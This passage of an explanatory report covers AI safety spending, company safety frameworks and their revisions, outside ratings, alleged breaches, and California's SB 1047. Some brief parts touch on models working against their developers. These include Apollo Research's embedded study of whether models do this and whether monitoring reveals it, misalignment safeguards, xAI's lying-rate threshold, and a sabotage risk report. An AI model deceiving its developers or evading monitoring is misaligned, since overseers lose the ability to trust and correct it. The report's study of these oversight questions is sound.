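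Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. In a September interview with *MIT Technology Review*, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety.

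This could be a larger commitment than the one OpenAI failed to keep. If the company's total compute has more than quadrupled since July 2023, which is very likely, then 5 percent of it exceeds 20 percent of what OpenAI had then. But the commitment could also include very little research. Suppose monitoring covers a quarter of OpenAI's computing work and adds 20 percent to the compute that work requires. Monitoring alone would use 5 percent of the company's compute, the lower end of Chen's range, or 10 percent if it covered half the work. Monitoring models for misconduct is valuable, and it was urgent after the attack on Hugging Face, but researchers don't necessarily learn from it how to build models that need less monitoring.

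Restricting a dangerous model doesn't automatically free chips for safety work either. On 7 August, OpenAI moved its unreleased model Astra into more secure computing environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the other classes had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra's class beforehand, so the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI's explanation is that compute remains valuable and moves to other uses. One week of data can't establish where the chips ended up in the long run, but a company that wants them used for safety research evidently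 has to assign them to it.

Anthropic's largest announced shift of staff to safety projects came in November 2026, when it said it was moving more than 100 employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, as it delayed the training of its next model. It had already moved dozens, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The first group came mainly from the teams that train models and those that run them efficiently for users. The company gives up their work on those teams for at least as long as they are away.

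The new assignments cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so they are not all research posts. Mathur also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These clusters should make the model weights harder to steal, which protects the public, but they also protect trade secrets that Anthropic would want to keep from competitors anyway.

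At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. One of the index's six categories, existential safety, covers a company's technical safety research, support for outside research, strategy and internal controls. In that category, Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and the other six companies failed. The panel judged whether each company's efforts were good enough for the danger, which depends on more than spending, and the grades do not rate research separately from strategy and controls.

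### Estimates of the total

*Safety Spending at Scale*, from EA Crux Project's wiki, estimates worldwide spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year on safety, compared with more than $100 billion on capabilities. It is the only worldwide estimate in the table below and deserves little confidence. The other rows give dated commitments for comparison.

| Date | What the figure covers | Safety | Capabilities |
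|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI's promise to Superalignment | 20 percent of the compute it had secured, over four years | The remaining 80 percent, at most |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project, all funders | £27 million, or about $36 million | None |
| September 2026 | Chen's figure for OpenAI | 5 to 10 percent of compute, moved from training | Not stated |
| Undated | EA Crux Project's estimate for the world | $700 million to $1.25 billion a year | Over $100 billion a year |

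The wiki puts the ratio of capability spending to safety spending at roughly 100 or 150 to one. Dividing $100 billion in capability spending by the wiki's own safety figures gives a range from 80 to 143. Another of its estimates, which it links to, puts current safety research at about $500 million a year. On any of these figures, companies spend far more on making AI more capable than on safety, but the figures differ too much to tell whether safety's share is rising or falling.

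The main difficulty is deciding what to count as safety spending. Suppose an AI company, Alder, spends $10 million on studying how models deceive people, $30 million on monitoring its own agents, $20 million on protecting its model weights and $40 million on training its product to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Its safety budget could be anywhere from $10 million to $100 million, depending on which items count. Customers want a product that follows instructions, so Alder would have paid for much of that training even if it cared nothing about catastrophe.

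Outside grants raise the same problem. As part of their Alignment Project grant, Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether a technical change can make training faster and improve a model's performance. If it can, a safety fund will have paid for an advance in capabilities. That would not make it a bad grant, because developers are more likely to adopt a safer method if it also works better.

Companies also choose which figures to release. An outsider can't check Chen's figure of 5 to 10 percent without knowing the total, the period and the projects included. Adding up announcements can count the same money twice, since OpenAI's £5.6 million is part of both its own safety spending and the Alignment Project's £27 million. An announced sum may also never be spent, as happened with the Superalignment team.

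The Alignment Project is small by any of these measures. Even if its funders spent all £27 million in one year, that would be 3 to 5 percent of the wiki's estimate of worldwide safety spending. At $100 billion a year, the industry spends that much on capabilities in just over three hours.

### Whether company support compromises the research

Critics of company funding worry that researchers who hope for another grant will avoid questions whose answers could embarrass the company, and that companies will fund only the questions they like. Both could happen without anyone falsifying a result, so the influence would be hard to detect in any single paper.

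The Alignment Project has some protection against this. OpenAI said that its contribution would not affect the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, and AISI oversees the selection. Pooling the money would also make it hard for OpenAI to punish one researcher by withholding support. The grant to Scientist AI is also reassuring. That project limits a system's agency, while the leading labs are building increasingly independent agents, so a company steering the fund for its own benefit would have little reason to favour it.

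Some ties remain through the advisory board, which includes Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. AISI credits its reviewers and moderation board with assessing proposals, so advisory board members may have no say over individual grants. The advisory board also includes Bengio, whose organisation won a grant, so conflicts of interest do not come only from companies. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) placed the new money in the context of "questions over digital sovereignty", meaning Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies.

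AISI is probably in a more delicate position than the researchers it funds, because it tests the models of companies that now help pay for its flagship grant programme. OpenAI's money goes to outside researchers rather than to AISI's testers, and £5.6 million is too little to buy a government's favour. But AISI will want contributions for later rounds, and it needs the companies' cooperation to test their models. There is no published instance of AISI softening a finding for a funder. The arrangement would still be safer if public money covered the whole programme, and a government could easily afford one of this size.

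A fund for alignment research also favours work on how to make powerful AI systems behave as intended, which assumes that somebody will build them. Research on whether companies should build them at all, or on how a government could stop them, needs other sponsors.

The usual reply to these worries is that outsiders can't do the most important experiments without the companies. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it announced its grant, saying that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support independent research and conceptual approaches suited to work outside the leading labs. But AISI provides compute and mentoring as well as money, so its researchers don't have to rely on a company for chips. Bergemann and Morris can do much of their theoretical work without inside access to OpenAI.

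Other questions require inside access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, examines the terms. Apollo has six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind such an attempt. An outsider with only the released product could make some progress on the second question but very little on the others.

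Apollo's access includes unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible. In return, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two published reports, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

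thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the access too narrow to count as employee-level, and notes that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Their objection has force, because an employee's account of a problem is most useful when no document records it, and that is where OpenAI's confirmation matters most. However, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

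A company therefore threatens researchers' independence more by controlling what they can access than by contributing a minority share of a pooled fund. Employees face a similar problem. OpenAI's Superalignment team had the company's models close at hand, but OpenAI could still hold back the team's research by refusing it chips.

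## The companies' own safety frameworks, 2023–2026

OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research went wrong partly because nobody had defined it. A safety framework ought to avoid this, since the company has to specify its tests and responses in advance.

### How a framework works

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The steps below follow one of its thresholds, as worded in May 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, reproduces that wording.

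1. The company sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and using them.
2. It tests new models for that ability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, checked how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and set it questions from a public biology benchmark. Testers have to draw out the best the model can do, because a careless test makes a dangerous model look safe.
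3. If a model crosses the threshold, the company applies safeguards that it specified beforehand. Anthropic called its set AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic planned classifiers (AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers), slower checks for misuse that slips past them, and tight limits on which staff could reach the model weights. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to hold the model back.
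4. Somebody decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and the second step turned out to be the hardest. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low (Anthropic, 2026). But passing a written test doesn't prove an ability to build a weapon, so Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a trial in a working biology laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available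 by the time they finish. In doubtful cases, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI would class a model as Critical for cyberattacks if, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule this out for Astra and paused some of its work.

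### From one policy to twelve

METR had proposed such policies earlier in 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul later that month, and four more have joined since.

Each signatory promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to follow it. The framework had to set thresholds for severe risks and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below the thresholds. A company that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

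METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered three policies. By December 2025, twelve signatories had published a policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six others that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung, appear in neither group. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, had not signed.

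xAI met the deadline only in form. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders and a fuller version in August, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts.

The twelve frameworks differ a good deal. All of them describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and how the company will update the policy. But METR found capability thresholds in only nine of them, and none in Cohere's, Naver's or NVIDIA's. Without a threshold, it is hard to know what would trigger a framework's other measures. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. It leaves out the danger of AI systems acting autonomously because, Cohere says, research into how likely this is lacks mature methods.

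### What the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They compared the twelve frameworks with established practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, scoring each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. A company that said it "may consider" a measure scored lower than one that promised to take it.

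The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them with safeguards, and governs the whole process. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent on these, which gave it an overall score of 34 percent, the highest of the twelve companies. The median overall score was 18 percent.

The table shows these totals alongside METR's findings on whether each company had set conditions under which it would stop. Both assessments predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

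| Company | Score | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
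| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

The median score was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a young industry, when other industries have had decades of practice. So they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The result was 54 percent, which means a typical company could triple its score by adopting provisions that already exist.

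Companies could gain most by copying each other in governance, where their best provisions together score 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help less in risk analysis, where even the best provisions together score only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" that are open to interpretation.

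A high score does not show that a company is safe, because a company can earn points for a precise threshold set far too high or for a promise it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without the published test results that its framework called for. The draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests, and a month later xAI left them out of the final version.

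Clear drafting also raises a company's score in the ranking. Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind, but Google ranks well ahead in two other assessments that also cover research and testing. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. SaferAI discloses this and has published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 was favoured.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index has a wider scope, and only four of its 37 indicators concern frameworks. Its panel gave Anthropic B- for its framework, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and xAI D. Z.ai and Alibaba, which had published no framework, got D-, largely because of Chinese regulation. DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

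The institute campaigns as well as assessing companies. It organised the March 2023 open letter calling on labs to pause training for six months, and its index gives companies credit for endorsing another appeal it organised, the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. That indicator belongs to a different category and shouldn't affect the grades for frameworks. But the reviewers could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't trace a C+ to its causes as they can with SaferAI's percentages.

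The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. This finding relies less on judgement than others in the index, because readers can compare the old and new texts themselves.

### Early exits and small repairs

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic later widened this exception. From the second version on, the company could loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic also committed to pressing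 the US government to act.

OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in the same update OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

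Anthropic made smaller changes too. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had failed to follow its own policy in several ways. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests to six months. It deserves credit for disclosing lapses that outsiders would have struggled to discover, but it responded to the missed deadline by giving itself more time.

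Anthropic's change to its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 is harder to dismiss. The standard's protections had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own, and called this a minor revision. Perhaps no company could yet stop a skilled employee from stealing model weights, but if so, Anthropic learned or admitted this just when the standard was about to apply.

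### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 omits that language.

In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists measures for each threshold in two columns, one for what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help an expert team create a new kind of biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that its developer, whichever company that is, secure it roughly well enough to resist state-backed thieves. Anthropic's own commitments are more modest. It will extend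 protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more of the ways people might misuse the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to these threats early.

Anthropic also added a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report will cover its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why Anthropic went ahead with them. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself against, though it does not treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place, so the change weakened its promises about future models but not the protection of current ones.

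Anthropic's main reason is the problem of Alder and Birch. It argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also had practical reasons. Thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, which made it hard to persuade others to act when a model approached one. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need were also beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

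Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a less flattering reason for it. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." If a company has to stop when a test finds such a capability, it has a motive not to find one. Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

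The timing of one change to Anthropic's policy shows why the pressure mattered. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of AI systems pursuing aims of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, under a separate promise, and that report covered related issues.

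Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) refines the new threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of progress doubles and automation is a likely cause. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. A model could therefore make every researcher twice as productive without coming near the threshold.

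### What the critics answered

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. The company's defence is that it had never bound itself unconditionally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had long warned in its text that it might do so if competitors didn't adopt similar rules. He grants that people could easily think the pledge was unconditional, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

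This concession doesn't satisfy everyone. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He wrote that they contrasted it with vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities and urged him to hold Anthropic to it. Even the original wording was ambiguous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that its system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause when safeguards fall behind.

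The escape clause is a defense against the charge that Anthropic had no right to change course, but not against the charge that it let recruits and the public rely on a firmer commitment than it was offering. Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul about models whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but changed their minds. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it wouldn't, they argue, admitting this is better than keeping the pledge and then using the escape clause, because relying on the clause would tempt Anthropic to play down the risk of each new model. They also value the Risk Reports, which go further than any structured reporting other companies publish.

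Williams and Freund still have substantial objections. A company that admits to unacceptable risk in a report and releases the model anyway will probably attract less attention than one that breaks a pledge to pause, which would cause a scandal and perhaps draw in regulators. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to cut from its reports, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget for its Roadmap goals, or a board vote before releasing a very capable model, without giving up much. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

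There is no case in which Anthropic needed to pause and refused, which I think would have been the strongest evidence against it. It withdrew its pledge to pause before the pledge had required any sacrifice, so nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept it. When Anthropic delayed the training of its next model in late 2026, its policy no longer contained the pledge.

Later revisions have increased scrutiny in some ways and reduced it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to ask for outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed internal access to the uncut reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

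### Alleged breaches

Outsiders can at least see when a company rewrites a rule in public. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, accuses other companies of breaking rules that were still in force. Gallagher describes the group's findings.

The most serious allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it classed as High for cyber capability. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which are protections in case the model works against its developers. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

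Gallagher reports that OpenAI defends itself by saying the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company says it meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it has no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the wording and found no ambiguity.

If OpenAI is right about what it meant, the duty depends on an ability that the company can't reliably measure, so it might never apply, however dangerous the model. That is a worse flaw in the framework than a single breach would be. No independent body could rule on the question before release, so OpenAI's interpretation stood by default.

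The allegation against Google rests more on inference. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It then said it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible, but a large jump on one benchmark doesn't prove it.

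In its August 2025 framework, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a model that carries out tasks than with one that only talks. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent.

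These accounts come from an accuser, and the companies' replies are mostly reported by her. But the accounts are fairly consistent. Each dispute is about whether a rule covers a particular model, and the company that wants to release the model decides whether it does.

Several laws now oblige developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they haven't removed this problem. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy California's law, and that document has risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI also keeps a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal obligations. So a company's detailed promises may be outside the document that the law requires it to follow.

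OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after the attack on Hugging Face and the tests of Astra. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). OpenAI was still working on the framework that would make this a rule. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and again before public release. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. SaferAI marks companies down for this kind of wording.

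### Can a company bind itself?

The case for flexible rules is stronger than these episodes suggest. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models did little except chat. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks unsupervised, and a company still strictly following the original tests would have missed much of the danger. The policy analyst Dean Ball similarly thinks legislation can't define the best technical standards while the technology changes so quickly. If Karnofsky is right about the pressure to find that a model is below a threshold, a strict rule may also distort the measurement it depends on.

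In the example of the rivals Alder and Birch, Birch gets its best outcome and Alder its worst if only Alder makes a promise. A clause that releases Alder from its promise when Birch is careless limits Alder's loss and might encourage Birch to take care.

But a pledge only matters when the company would rather break it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers they depend on won't tolerate safety promises that reduce returns. If a company can rewrite its rule at that point, the rule doesn't constrain it. I think this goes slightly too far, since a public retreat damages a company's reputation and may drive away some staff. Anthropic faced these consequences in February 2026, but they weren't serious enough to change its decision.

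Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses referring to competitors could also let standards slip across the industry. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. If they take turns releasing models that each add the full 10%, the risk more than doubles after eight releases (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14) without either company breaking its rule.

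Much of the argument for flexibility shows that somebody should be able to revise the rules, without showing that it should be the company that profits from the revision. In accounting, as Gallagher notes, a specialist non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so the standards can change without each company rewriting its own. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing in version 3.0 that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments were good enough.

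Auditors alone would not fill the gap, because they also need a meaningful standard to audit against. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal document for California, since Anthropic designed that document to be easy to satisfy.

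## 2024: the fight over California's SB 1047

The White House pledges and the companies' frameworks carried no legal penalties. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wanted to make much of their content mandatory. He published an outline in September 2023, the month Anthropic issued its first framework, and introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. The California legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

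### What the bill required

The February version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, and set no minimum cost. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to Digital Policy Alert, this meant it could reasonably rule out that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A developer that couldn't do this had to take further precautions, including making sure it could shut the model down. Developers also had to file certifications with a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

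This test was hard to apply because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption that came with a positive determination and adding outside audits.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would update the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

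The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included equally severe damage from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

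The table compares the main duties with what leading companies had already promised at the White House and in Seoul.

| Duty in the final bill | Earlier voluntary promise |
|---|---|
| Write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol, with limited redactions | Yes, in Seoul |
| Test whether a model could cause critical harm, and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Yes for the tests, no for the records |
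| Protect the model from theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers | Largely, at the White House |
| Not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Largely, in Seoul, but each company set its own thresholds |
| Be able to shut down training and every copy under the developer's control | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 | No |
| Report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours | Only a general promise to share information with governments |
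| Let staff report dangers to the state without retaliation | No |
| Pay penalties and damages for violations | No |

The bill's ban on unreasonable risk would have covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release, with exceptions such as training and evaluating that model. A lab would have had to assess an unreleased model before using it to help build the next one.

SB 1047 did not require developers to get a licence. In a letter to Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, Wiener noted that Altman had recommended licensing, which Wiener considered too invasive (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024)). But the bill let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the rules, so the state had an indirect way to block a model.

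Fines applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and then $30 million, which is small compared with the $500 million of damage in the bill's definition of critical harm. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which would probably have worried a large lab more.

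### What Anthropic's amendments changed

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, and listed changes that would win its support. It objected mainly that the state could sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred, and so enforce standards before the field had settled on any. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on their own framework, yet its first use in a product launch uncovered many ambiguities. The company wanted developers to decide what their protocols contained. Under its proposal, the state would check that developers were honest about their protocols, and a developer would share liability if a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe.

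Three weeks earlier, Wiener had described the bill differently in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), telling the start-up incubator and the venture capital firm that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. He then accepted amendments that narrowed enforcement before any harm occurred, which suggests that Anthropic had read the July text correctly.

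| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Allow enforcement before harm only if a company lacks a protocol, breaks it or lies about it, or if catastrophe is imminent | Fines only after harm or for an imminent threat, but injunctions for any violation |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Included |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency would write binding rules for audits |
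| Drop rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Dropped |
| Drop references to perjury | Dropped |
| Drop identity checks on customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Kept broad, with contractors and unpaid advisers included |

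These amendments moved the bill from prevention towards deterrence. Liability can deter a company only up to the value of what it has to lose. If a company worth $5 billion releases a model that causes $50 billion of damage, its owners bear at most a tenth of the loss. Anthropic, by contrast, feared that officials with no experience of building frontier models would lock the industry into poor safety practices.

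Amodei had been more willing to accept prescriptive rules in 2023, when he asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests. In its next letter on the bill, Anthropic wrote that such rules often work in mature industries like aerospace and cars, and that AI might be ready for them in as little as two or three years. The company asked for less when it had an actual bill to consider, though this was partly consistent with what Amodei had told the Senate about how hard AI systems were to measure.

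Anthropic sent that letter to Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as roughly halfway between the original and its own proposal, and judged that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this" and did not ask Newsom to sign. It particularly valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety protocols, since nothing at the time stopped them from making misleading claims about those protocols. It still worried about injunctions, how the state would run the audits, and the requests that Wiener had refused.

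### The other companies

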